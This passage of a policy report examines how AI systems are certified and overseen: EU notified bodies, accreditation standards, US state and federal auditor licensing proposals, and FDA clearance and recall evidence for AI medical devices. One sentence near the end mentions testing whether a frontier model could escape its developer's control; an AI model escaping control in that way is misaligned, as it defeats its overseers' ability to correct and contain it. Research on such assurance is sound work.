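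Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but the Paris court of appeal held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. A patient in one country could therefore have a better claim against the certifier than a patient in another, even though the same certificate had allowed the product onto both markets.

PIP deceived its auditors, so the case provides little evidence about how well notified bodies assess honest companies. It does show how far a certifier can be misled if it relies on documents and announced visits. An AI company could commit a similar fraud by having the notified body assess one model and supplying customers with another. If the software ran on the company's own servers, a hospital might never notice the switch.

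The EU tightened device law after the PIP scandal. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, a notified body must audit the manufacturer at least once a year and, at least once every five years, visit unannounced and test products. Annex VII of the AI Act has no equivalent rule on unannounced visits. The maker of the early-warning score would face these visits because device law applies to the score, but the maker of the camera software that recognises patients would not.

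Some of the stricter device rules may not last. Taylor (2026), in *Euro Roundup*, reports that device certificates currently expire after five years and that the Commission wants to replace this limit with periodic reviews scaled to the risk. In Al-Faruque's *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR, IVDR revision* (2026), the device certifiers' association Team-NB warns that other proposed changes, which would ease checks after sale, may compromise patient safety. Its members are paid for such checks, but the warning deserves some weight because reports from patients and doctors exposed the PIP fraud after audits had missed it.

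### Too few assessors

The Medical Devices Regulation, a stricter law than the one it replaced, took effect before there were enough notified bodies. Manufacturers needed new certificates for many products already on sale. In its January 2023 proposal to extend the deadlines, the Commission counted 36 notified bodies under the new law. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. More than 17,000 certificates under the old law were due to expire in the first five months of 2024.

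In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, manufacturers reported that certification typically took 13 to 18 months, about twice as long as under the old law. The EU responded in 2023 by extending the deadlines for existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class. The extension kept useful devices available, but it let products stay on the market for years without being assessed against the stricter rules.

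Capacity has since grown. BVMed's *Simplification* (2025), a position paper from the German medical technology association, counted 51 notified bodies under the regulation, almost all of them authorised to assess medical software. These bodies are a useful base for the AI Act, but the count doesn't show how many of their staff can judge whether a training set is suitable or design a test for a machine-learning model.

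In October 2025, Team-NB said that a lack of organisations to review AI devices could "massively hinder" the Act, as Taylor reported in *Euro Roundup* (2025). In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for AI in medical devices by a year, to August 2028, but Team-NB argued that this was not enough. It thought designations might not begin until early 2027, because the EU and the member states still had to adopt the necessary implementing acts. That would leave less than two years for member states to designate the certifiers and for the certifiers to assess the products. Team-NB predicted bottlenecks and a "failed implementation" of the Act for medical devices.

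Team-NB has a reason to stress the danger, since its members would benefit from an easier designation process, but its concern about the timetable has some official support. In the 2026 regulation's introductory text, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the EU legislature acknowledged delays in setting up national frameworks for conformity assessment.

If Team-NB is right about when designations can start, there were still no notified bodies under the AI Act in mid-2026, but some certifiers had begun to prepare. The German testing company DEKRA (2026) announced in March 2026 that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited it for remote biometric, emotion-recognition and biometric-categorisation systems. Accreditation is evidence of competence, but a member state still has to designate the company before it can act as a notified body.

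A shortage in 2028 would mainly affect new early-warning scores and those with significant design changes, because other scores already on the market can stay there without meeting the AI Act's requirements. A provider with a more accurate version might have to wait a year or more for its certificate. Until then, a hospital could buy only the older version, which the Act would not have required anyone to assess.

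## How certifiers are accredited and licensed

A hospital that buys certified software relies on the certifier's judgement but usually knows as little about the certifier as about the software. Under accreditation, an accreditation body assesses the certifier. No authority oversees the accreditation bodies, so they review one another. Every few years, bodies from other countries read each one's files and watch its assessors work.

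Each EU member state appoints a single national accreditation body, which must not make a profit or compete with the certifiers it assesses. In the United States, certifiers can choose among several private accreditation bodies. Accreditation alone gives no legal power, so DEKRA's Dutch accreditation did not make it a notified body.

### One accreditation from start to finish

A testing company that wants to offer voluntary certificates for hiring tools starts by defining its scope, such as "software that ranks job applicants", and describing the requirements the software must meet and how its staff will check them. Accreditation covers only the stated activity, so a long record of inspecting lifts would not help the company much.

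The accreditation body first reviews the company's documents to check staff qualifications, contracts, complaint procedures and possible conflicts of interest. For example, the company must not certify a tool it helped design, and the person who evaluates a tool must not also decide whether to certify it.

Assessors then visit the company's office, interview staff and read the files of completed cases. They might take one tool that passed and trace each requirement back to the evidence for it. In a witnessed audit, they also watch the company's auditors at work on a client's premises, to judge the auditors rather than the client's tool. If an auditor accepts the client's accuracy figures for women without asking how many women were in the test data, the assessors can record a fault that the company has to correct.

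Once the certifier has dealt with any faults, people who took no part in the assessment decide whether to accredit it. An accreditation cycle lasts up to five years. Assessors must return at least every two years and can make an extra visit after a complaint. If they find a serious problem, the accreditation body can suspend the certifier's accreditation for some or all of its scope. The certifier then cannot issue accredited certificates for that work until it has fixed the problem, and it may lose its accreditation altogether. Accreditation bodies publish the scope and status of the certifiers they accredit, so even a small hospital can look them up.

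These visits cover only a sample of the certifier's work. If 5% of its certificates are wrong and the assessors examine 12 cases at random, their chance of seeing at least one wrong certificate is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. If 1% are wrong, the chance is about 11%. Both figures assume that the assessors recognise every mistake they see. Assessors are therefore more likely to find a bad procedure, which affects every case, than an occasional bad judgement.

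### What the standards govern

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC publish separate rules for accreditation bodies, for two kinds of certifier and for laboratories.

| Standard | Who follows it | Some of its main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Assess certifiers and laboratories impartially, and do not sell the services they accredit |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Evaluate against stated requirements, and leave the decision to someone who did not do the evaluation |
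| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Audit in two stages, return every year and recertify every three years |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Use valid methods, evaluate the uncertainty of measurements and monitor the quality of results |

None of these standards contains a test for AI. A certifier of hiring tools has to find or write one, and the accreditation body then checks whether the certifier is competent to use it.

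### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Many buyers will first encounter accreditation through ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard published in 2023. To be certified, a company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, run internal audits and correct the problems it finds. It must also go through a list of suggested controls and justify any it leaves out. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers.

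An auditor visiting the provider of an early-warning score might ask how the company approves a new version, then look for records showing that it followed the procedure. The auditor would not normally run the score on patient records, and the standard sets no minimum accuracy. The certificate still gives a hospital some evidence that somebody at the company is responsible for complaints and failed updates.

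ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not allow a certified company to use the certification mark in a way that suggests its products conform. If a sales brochure presents an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that a score is accurate, the hospital has good reason to be suspicious.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for the certifiers that issue these certificates. Their audit teams must know about AI as well as management systems, and the certifiers must allow enough audit time for the size and complexity of the client's AI work. A firm that has audited only information security would have to train or hire people first.

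### California's designation and registry

Several governments are building their own checks on AI assessors alongside ordinary accreditation. On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws that create such checks. Under the first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), the state will designate private assessors of AI systems as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028. It must consider whether an applicant can assess risk, has enough technical staff and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO can accept a market-rate fee from a company it assesses if the fee does not depend on the result.

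Developers do not have to use an IVO, and the law offers less reward for doing so than its sponsors first planned. In the version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analysed in April 2025, a developer sued over an injury could have claimed civil immunity by showing that an approved body had certified the product at the time. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that lawmakers weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove, and later dropped the presumption too. In the final law, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm.

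The change was probably sensible while the tests are so new. Full immunity would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, but also to look for the easiest certifier. A patient harmed by a certified product can still argue that the certifier missed something.

The second law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law must register first. To register, an auditor must describe to the state its services, any accreditations it holds and its standard procedure, including the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate.

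The law does not require the state to test auditors' competence before registering them, and relies more on rules of conduct and complaints. For example, an auditor may not audit its own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was an employee of the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Each report must describe any important gaps in the information or access the auditor received. The agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the registry. Licensed accountants and their firms can follow their own professional rules on reporting and independence instead.

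Auditors must print their registration number on their advertising. Some buyers may mistake the number for an endorsement, although the registry must state that registration is not one. The audit report goes to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. A hospital considering that company's product would have to ask for a copy, and could make receiving one a condition of the purchase.

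Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, told CIO Dive that the laws would make companies more aware of the available assessors. She expected the laws to be a first step towards a system that requires more audits.

### Licences for auditors of frontier developers

Under Illinois law, large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) must undergo an annual independent audit from 2028. The Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426* directed the legislature's technology commission to study whether the state should have a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) and, if so, whether it should license them. The report was due on 1 November 2026, but it is unclear whether the commission met that deadline.

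At the federal level, Representative Jay Obernolte circulated a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. According to his office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would check whether the developer followed its own safety framework and whether the framework was adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or used obsolete methods.

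The draft would also protect IVOs from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. That might persuade more firms to audit models, since a frontier model's failure could cost far more than a small auditor could pay. But it would rule out lawsuits like the one Elisabeth Schmitt brought against TÜV Rheinland over her breast implants. Regulators would then have to rely much more on the threat of revoking licences to keep auditors careful.

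Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) says a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee IVOs and would have 180 days to make the licensing rules. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, and it was still there in September.

The AI company Anthropic has circulated a competing draft bill, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the draft also requires outside evaluations but sets no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators, who could certify themselves. They would only have to register with the Commerce Department, according to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a newsletter summary of the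 Politico story. Developers could pay evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result.

| Proposal or law | What an assessor needs | Must developers use an assessor? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | State designation to call itself an IVO | No |
| California AB 1405 | Registration, from 2029 | No |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Federal licence | Yes, for frontier developers it covers |
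| Anthropic's draft | Registration, with no licence | Yes, for frontier developers it covers |

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected that evaluators under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The objection is strong because the law would force developers to buy an audit without giving them any reason to want a strict one. Licensing sets a minimum quality, but evaluators would still have an incentive to be lenient because developers could choose the easiest licensed one.

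One argument against licences is that a government that controls who may audit AI companies could favour friendly auditors or use the process to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim, who is very critical of the draft, attributes its caution partly to the executive branch having targeted Anthropic. A right to challenge licensing decisions in court would reduce this danger, and the Commerce Department could still set standards for auditors. Hashim points out that the draft would never let the department set such standards.

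Anthropic has since promised changes. Its head of federal affairs said the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other criticisms. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override Illinois's frontier AI law, so the quality of any federal licence would matter even more.

These federal proposals would help most buyers only indirectly. The audits would cover catastrophic risks from frontier models, such as help with biological weapons, and would not show whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly. Under the June draft, the audit results would go to CAISI and to state attorneys general who asked for them, so a hospital might never see them.

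### Certifying people, processes or firms

AI assurance is a broad term for services that measure and report how trustworthy AI systems are. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK market and estimates that they contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third-party firms make up a fairly small part of this market. To improve quality, the department considered certifying individual professionals, certifying assessment processes or accrediting firms.

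A professional certificate would show that an auditor has suitable training. It would help a hospital choose a consultant, but the consultant's employer might still allow too little time for the work or press the consultant to please a client. Process certification would cover an assessor's method, which is useful only if the method is good. Accreditation of a firm would cover its staff, procedures and independence, so it would give a buyer the most assurance but would also require the most agreement about what good work looks like.

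The department planned to begin with the professionals. This is reasonable while methods are changing, because a well-trained auditor can adopt a better test without waiting for someone to rewrite a scheme. But buyers will have to wait longer for a way to judge the firms they hire.

The European AI Office is working on qualification requirements for the evaluators that providers hire to test general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the risk they are testing for, have the skills to evaluate it, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

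The office presented its proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026. They asked for clarifications and made suggestions, including on how to score financial and managerial independence. In its October report, the office said its views could change. Under the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), it chose participants partly for their experience of evaluating such models, so some of them will probably be scored under the system they helped to shape. The office needed their expertise, but it should be wary of criteria that favour established evaluators.

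A score could give providers more information than an accreditation, which an evaluator either has or lacks. But if the office simply added the two parts of the score together, excellent technical skills could make up for close financial ties to the provider. A minimum score for independence would prevent this. The think tank interface has instead called for a clear accreditation scheme and a rule that providers must use outside assessors unless a four-week search finds no qualified ones.

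### Competence without a settled method

Accreditation works best when assessors agree on how to do a test. A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water can test a sample with a known lead content, and the accreditation body can check the result. Hiring tools have no equivalent agreed sample, and competent assessors may disagree about which groups of applicants to compare, which data to use and how large a gap in accuracy to accept.

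In their emotion-recognition trial, Autischer and colleagues passed a model that was more than 20 percentage points less accurate on the oldest faces. Another team could have used the same catalogue of questions and failed it. An accreditation body could have confirmed that both teams were qualified, independent and careful with their records, but it would have had no way to tell which verdict was right.

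The new US laws leave this problem largely unsolved. Auditors on California's registry must follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". IVO applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. An earlier version of SB 813, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have had a state commission publish standards for the assessments, with a basic level for legal compliance and an advanced level for safety. Lawmakers removed the commission, and the agency now must consider existing standards when it decides who qualifies. Two state-designated IVOs could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

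One argument for accrediting certifiers before there is agreement on methods is that agreement develops as the methods are used, so waiting for it could take a very long time. Early schemes give assessors paid work and give regulators a reason to compare assessors' practices. SB 813 provides for some of this by having engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts join working groups on standards and criteria, and by requiring the agency to revise its criteria as the technology changes.

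ISO/IEC 17025, the standard used to accredit laboratories, lets a laboratory use a method it has developed itself if it first validates the method by showing that it is fit for its intended use. A certifier could validate its methods for auditing AI in a similar way. For example, it could build a hiring tool designed to mark down applicants with foreign nursing qualifications, mix it with fair tools, and see whether its auditors find the biased one. Several certifiers could also test the same tool without seeing each other's results. If their verdicts differed widely, buyers would know not to rely on any one of them yet.

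Accreditation requires evidence that a certifier's method works, even if not everyone accepts the method. This evidence is much easier to get for bias in a hiring tool than for a frontier model escaping its developer's control, because nobody can safely create many realistic examples of an escape. Testing certifiers with planted faults also only shows whether they can find problems that somebody has already thought of. To learn about other problems, certifiers have to compare their verdicts with what happens after the product goes into use.

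California's scheme does little to encourage that comparison. Each IVO must send the state an annual report summarising its methods, with redactions to protect trade secrets and security, but it does not have to report how the systems it assessed performed later. An earlier draft required IVOs to report on whether existing evaluation resources and safeguards were adequate, but lawmakers also removed that requirement. A federal agency that could revoke licences for obsolete methods would face the same difficulty, because it would need results from the field to identify those methods. A hospital offered an accredited certificate for a hiring tool can ask the certifier which planted or real faults its test has found, and how many it has missed.

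## How the FDA clears AI medical devices

In the United States, the maker of an early-warning score usually needs a decision from the FDA, a government agency, before it can sell to hospitals. The FDA reviews medical devices, a legal category that includes much of the software that helps staff diagnose or treat patients. In the EU, a company applying to a notified body can choose which one certifies its device, but in the United States the FDA always makes the final decision.

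The FDA authorises AI devices through 510(k) clearance, De Novo classification or premarket approval. The route depends on how risky the device is and whether a similar one is already on the market.

| Route | Which devices use it | What the company must show | AI devices by August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate-risk devices that resemble one already on the market | The device is substantially equivalent to the earlier one | 877 |
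| De Novo classification | Low- or moderate-risk devices of a new type | The device is reasonably safe and effective under rules the FDA sets for the new type | 22 |
| Premarket approval | The highest-risk devices | Scientific evidence gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective | 4 |

Nearly all AI medical devices take the 510(k) route. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory affairs, reported that 877 (97%) of the 903 devices on the FDA's AI list in August 2024 had taken it. Another 22 took the De Novo route, which leaves four for premarket approval.

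Strictly speaking, the FDA approves only devices that go through premarket approval, but people often use "FDA-approved" for devices that took other routes too. A hospital that sees the phrase in a brochure should check which route the device took, because a cleared device can have much less evidence behind it.

### A 510(k) from start to finish

A company that has built a new early-warning score first states the score's intended use, such as alerting staff to adults on ordinary wards who are likely to need intensive care within 24 hours. If the FDA clears the score for that use, the company cannot market it for children's wards.

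The company then chooses a predicate, a device with the same intended use that is already legally on the market. It might pick a score that the FDA cleared in 2021. That score often had its own predicate, so a chain of comparisons can go back through several products.

Next, the company compares the two devices. The older score might use a simple formula and 12 measurements, while the new one uses a neural network and 60 measurements. The FDA accepts technical differences like these if they don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness and the company shows that the new score is as safe and effective as the old one.

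To show this, the company might run its score on the stored records of 50,000 past admissions and report how many deteriorations it would have caught, how early, and with how many false alarms. It would also submit the results of its software and cybersecurity tests. A 510(k) does not require prospective testing, which would mean trying the score on new patients and following what happens to them.

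The FDA can ask for more information before it decides whether to clear a device. If it finds the device substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, the company can start selling it. If not, the company can submit a new 510(k) with better evidence or try another route. Significant later changes to the device may need a new 510(k), unless the FDA has already agreed to a plan for them.

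### What substantial equivalence leaves open

Clearance means that the FDA considers the new score as safe and effective as an earlier one. There may be no proof that either score saves lives. The company can also compare its results with those its competitor published, so the two scores may have been tested on different patients. The new score could then have a higher figure only because its test patients were easier to classify.

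Small losses could also add up along a chain of predicates. Suppose the original score caught 80% of deteriorations, and reviewers accepted a drop of two percentage points as close enough to equivalent. Five successive products could then lower the figure to 70% without any one comparison looking alarming. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that gaps in the evidence for one device can pass to the devices that use it as a predicate.

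The predicate method makes sense for a program that measures bones on X-rays. Its maker doesn't have to repeat work already done for similar programs, and a test on stored images can show fairly well whether the program measures correctly. The method suits an early-warning score less well, because the score helps patients only if staff respond usefully to its alerts.

The FDA doesn't test a score on each hospital's records or check whether a ward has enough nurses to respond to the alarms. The Epic index ranked patients much more accurately at one Yale campus than at another, and FDA clearance would have covered both.

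### The growing list of AI devices

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, from The Medical Futurist, counts 335 authorisations in 2025, up from 80 in 2019, and places 1,230 of the devices, about three-quarters, in radiology. Mesko still described 510(k) as the predominant route in September 2026, although the 97% figure dates from two years earlier.

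There are probably more AI devices than the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* includes. The FDA finds them by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, so it can miss a device whose maker describes the software in other words. According to the list, devices whose summaries are published too late for one update are added in a later one. A hospital that cannot find a product on the list should ask the provider for the product's FDA submission number before concluding that it has none.

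### Recalls soon after clearance

If clearance misses serious faults, some should later lead to recalls. A recall does not always require hospitals to return a product, since a company can often correct software where it is installed.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some of them many times, for a total of 182 recall events. Of these, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general.

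The researchers also sorted the devices by whether the FDA's public summaries reported any clinical validation. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for other devices. These companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events.

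These figures do not prove that weak review caused the recalls. Large public companies probably sell to more hospitals, so more people could notice a fault. A poor score that only three hospitals use might never be recalled. Some companies may also look harder for faults and report them more readily. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too quickly, which is plausible, but their data cannot separate this from the other explanations.

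The validation result has similar problems. A public summary may leave out a study the company carried out, and devices without a reported study may differ in other ways that make recalls more likely. The analysis adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020, but not for the number of users or whether the product included hardware.

The US health department, which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers, although they came from the FDA's public records.

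A later study suggests that hardware matters a lot. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled.

| Type of device | Number of devices | Share with a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
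| No information about a clinical study | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Before adjustment, devices without a clinical study were recalled three times as often as devices with one. The gap was much smaller once the researchers accounted for hardware and other characteristics. For a typical radiology device that combined software and hardware and had no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. Both estimates are very uncertain, with ranges of about 1% to 13% and 2% to 17%.

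Their statistical method deliberately pulls weak effects towards zero, so it may understate the benefit of a study. The sample of 43 recalled devices is too small to settle the question. The two studies give a hospital good reason to ask about clinical evidence, but they don't show how many recalls a stricter FDA review would have prevented.

Ren and colleagues also looked at the problems that users and manufacturers had reported. The most common kind, reported for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, concerned how the device was used, such as staff using the software in a way the manufacturer had not expected. A company that tests its software only on stored records will not discover this kind of problem.

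Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA either require prospective studies or issue temporary clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data. Temporary clearance is more attractive for software like early-warning scores, because a company could collect the data in ordinary use and hospitals wouldn't have to wait years for the product. The FDA would need to require data from several kinds of hospital, because companies could otherwise choose the sites where their scores worked best.

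### Few studies of patients' health

Recalls reveal only the faults that somebody noticed and acted on. A device can also produce useless scores without ever being recalled, so the evidence companies originally had matters too.

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the evidence available when the FDA authorised these devices. Companies reported clinical performance studies for about half of them and stated that they had done none for another quarter of the devices. Most of the studies looked back at existing data, and only 2% involved randomised trials. Fewer than a third gave results by sex, and about a quarter addressed age groups. A hospital with many patients over 80 therefore often could not tell from these studies how well a device worked for those patients.

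Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked only 34 devices, or 2.5%, to a registered trial. Three of the trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy or something similar. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34.

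Three is probably an undercount, because the researchers found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries and could have missed trials that companies registered later or left out. Some devices also don't need a trial of patients' survival. If a program only measures bones on an X-ray, evidence that the measurements are accurate may be enough. But early-warning scores are supposed to prevent deaths and emergency transfers, and evidence that a score ranks patients well does not show that it prevents either.

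### Private reviewers and the FDA

The FDA has also tried delegating part of its work to private organisations. In 1997, Congress created what is now the 510(k) Third Party Review Program. A company with an eligible device can submit its application to an FDA-accredited reviewer. The reviewer applies the FDA's criteria and recommends a decision, and the FDA has 30 days to make the final one.

Nearly half of the devices that Ren and colleagues studied (437 of 903) were eligible for the program, but few companies use it. The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026) counts 77 submissions for all medical devices in the 2023 financial year, 68 in 2024, 67 in 2025 and 43 in the first half of 2026. In 2025, the FDA authorised several times that many AI devices alone.

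Two of the FDA's nine accredited reviewers handled 244 of these 255 submissions. McCarty (2022) wrote in *FDA's third-party 510(k) review program losing traction* that the program may never have met the expectation that it would significantly reduce the FDA's workload.

By March 2026, 233 of the submissions had reached an outcome, and the private reviewers had recommended clearance for every one. The FDA cleared 203 and rejected nine. Companies withdrew another 16, and five ended in other ways.

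The reviewers made 233 favourable recommendations and no unfavourable ones. They may have been lenient, but they also let companies correct problems before sending the file to the FDA, so companies may have dropped many weak applications by then. The nine rejections are more informative, because in those cases the FDA disagreed with a reviewer who had considered the device ready.

It is harder to tell how often the FDA had to redo the reviewers' work. In its 2018 plan *Eliminating Routine FDA Re-Review of Third Party 510(k) Reviews*, the FDA said that repeating the review had been "routine for many types of devices". It set a goal that, by the end of fiscal year 2021, at least 85% of submissions would need no substantive second review.

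The 2026 performance report gives no re-review rate, so it does not show whether the FDA met that goal. The FDA asked for more information 64 times across the 233 submissions, or about once for every four. This count is only a rough guide to duplicated work, since FDA staff can recheck a file without asking questions. In the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA missed its 30-day limit for 29% of its decisions.

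The FDA's plan gave several reasons for the duplication. Until 2017, the law set the eligibility criteria, which admitted some complex devices unsuited to outside review. Private reviewers also lacked FDA staff's training, review templates and access to confidential records of earlier devices. The lack of access is hard to fix because the FDA cannot share companies' secrets. It matters especially for 510(k)s, where the reviewer has to compare a new device with an earlier one.

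The plan addressed this by excluding complex devices, training the reviewers and gradually checking less of their work. For example, the FDA might repeat a new reviewer's first ten reviews and, if they were good, audit only every fifth one after that. If it found a serious fault in an audit, it would resume full checks.

The program suggests that delegation saves little work until the regulator trusts the reviewers, and that the regulator has to redo much of their work to find out whether it can. The FDA's final check protects patients, since a careless reviewer cannot put a device on the market alone. The EU avoids this duplication by letting notified bodies issue certificates themselves, but a device they certify by mistake can then go straight to hospitals.

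Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, said in May 2025 that staff would look for ways to make the FDA's third-party review program more attractive, according to Enzyme's *Signs of Renewed Interests in FDA Third-Party Review Program* (2025).

### Software that escapes review

Some medical software never reaches the FDA or its private reviewers. The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law passed in 2016, excludes certain clinical decision support from the definition of a device. Clinical decision support is software that helps health professionals decide how to care for a patient. To qualify for the exclusion, it must meet four conditions:

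- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitoring equipment.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single laboratory result or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

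The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued three weeks earlier. As guidance, it does not bind companies or the FDA.

A program that lists approved treatments for a patient's asthma can be exempt from regulation as a medical device. The FDA does treat software as a device if it uses hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings to warn staff that a patient is deteriorating, because repeated readings form a pattern and staff must act on the alert quickly. It also treats sepsis alarm software as a device. Most early-warning scores therefore appear to need FDA authorisation, and a hospital should ask for an explanation if a provider says its score does not.

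Urgency affects whether the FDA reviews a program, because people under time pressure are more likely to follow a computer's suggestion without checking it. A program that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours will need review, while one that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may not.

The 2026 guidance also relaxed the rules for software that gives a single recommendation. Such software normally still counts as a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. One of the FDA's examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

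Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". In practice, companies will often decide whether the term applies to their own products. If a program recommends the wrong antibiotic, the hospital using it may be the first outside organisation able to notice.

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA Commissioner Makary said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They found it unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment. The policy may well bring useful tools to hospitals sooner, but it also moves work from the FDA to buyers, some of whom have nobody who can do it.

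| Software | What the FDA does | What the hospital still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared early-warning score | Compares it with an earlier device | Accuracy on its own patients, the alert threshold and the staff's response |
| Program that recommends the one appropriate antibiotic | Usually does not review it | Whether the evidence supports the recommendation, and whether it suits local patients and infections |
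| Program that lists asthma treatments | Does not review it | Whether the list is correct, complete and up to date |
| Program that ranks job applicants | Has no role | Everything the hospital needs to know |

The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* responded to the recall study by advising health care leaders to watch the evidence for cleared devices more closely. Software the FDA has not reviewed needs at least as much attention.

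The FDA's guidance recommends that companies explain in plain language how they developed and tested their software, and which patients the data came from. In one example, a company trained a program on 100,000 mammography cases from ten sites but did not disclose how the cases were spread across the sites or how many women had dense breasts. The FDA would treat that program as a device, because doctors could not judge whether its results applied to their patients. A hospital can ask the provider of any unreviewed program for the same details. If the provider refuses, the program may not qualify for the exclusion.

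## How a buyer scores an AI system with a rubric

A hospital can use a rubric to judge software that the FDA never reviews, and to determine what FDA clearance doesn't establish, such as how an early-warning score will work on its own wards. Unlike a certifier, the hospital can choose criteria that fit its patients and staff, but it has to write the rubric and find people who can apply it.

### Intended use and criteria

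The hospital starts by stating the intended use specifically enough to score, for example "Alert the rapid-response nurse to adults on general wards who are likely to need intensive care within 24 hours." Raters can tell from this statement which patients belong in the test data and who will have to answer the alarms, which they could not tell from a goal like "Improve patient safety."

The buyer chooses criteria that fit the system's intended use. For an early-warning score, a hospital might choose accuracy on its own patients, a manageable number of alerts, similar accuracy across patient groups, data security, and control over updates. Each criterion should cover one thing. If "accurate and secure" were a single criterion, raters could not sensibly score a product that was accurate but easy to hack.

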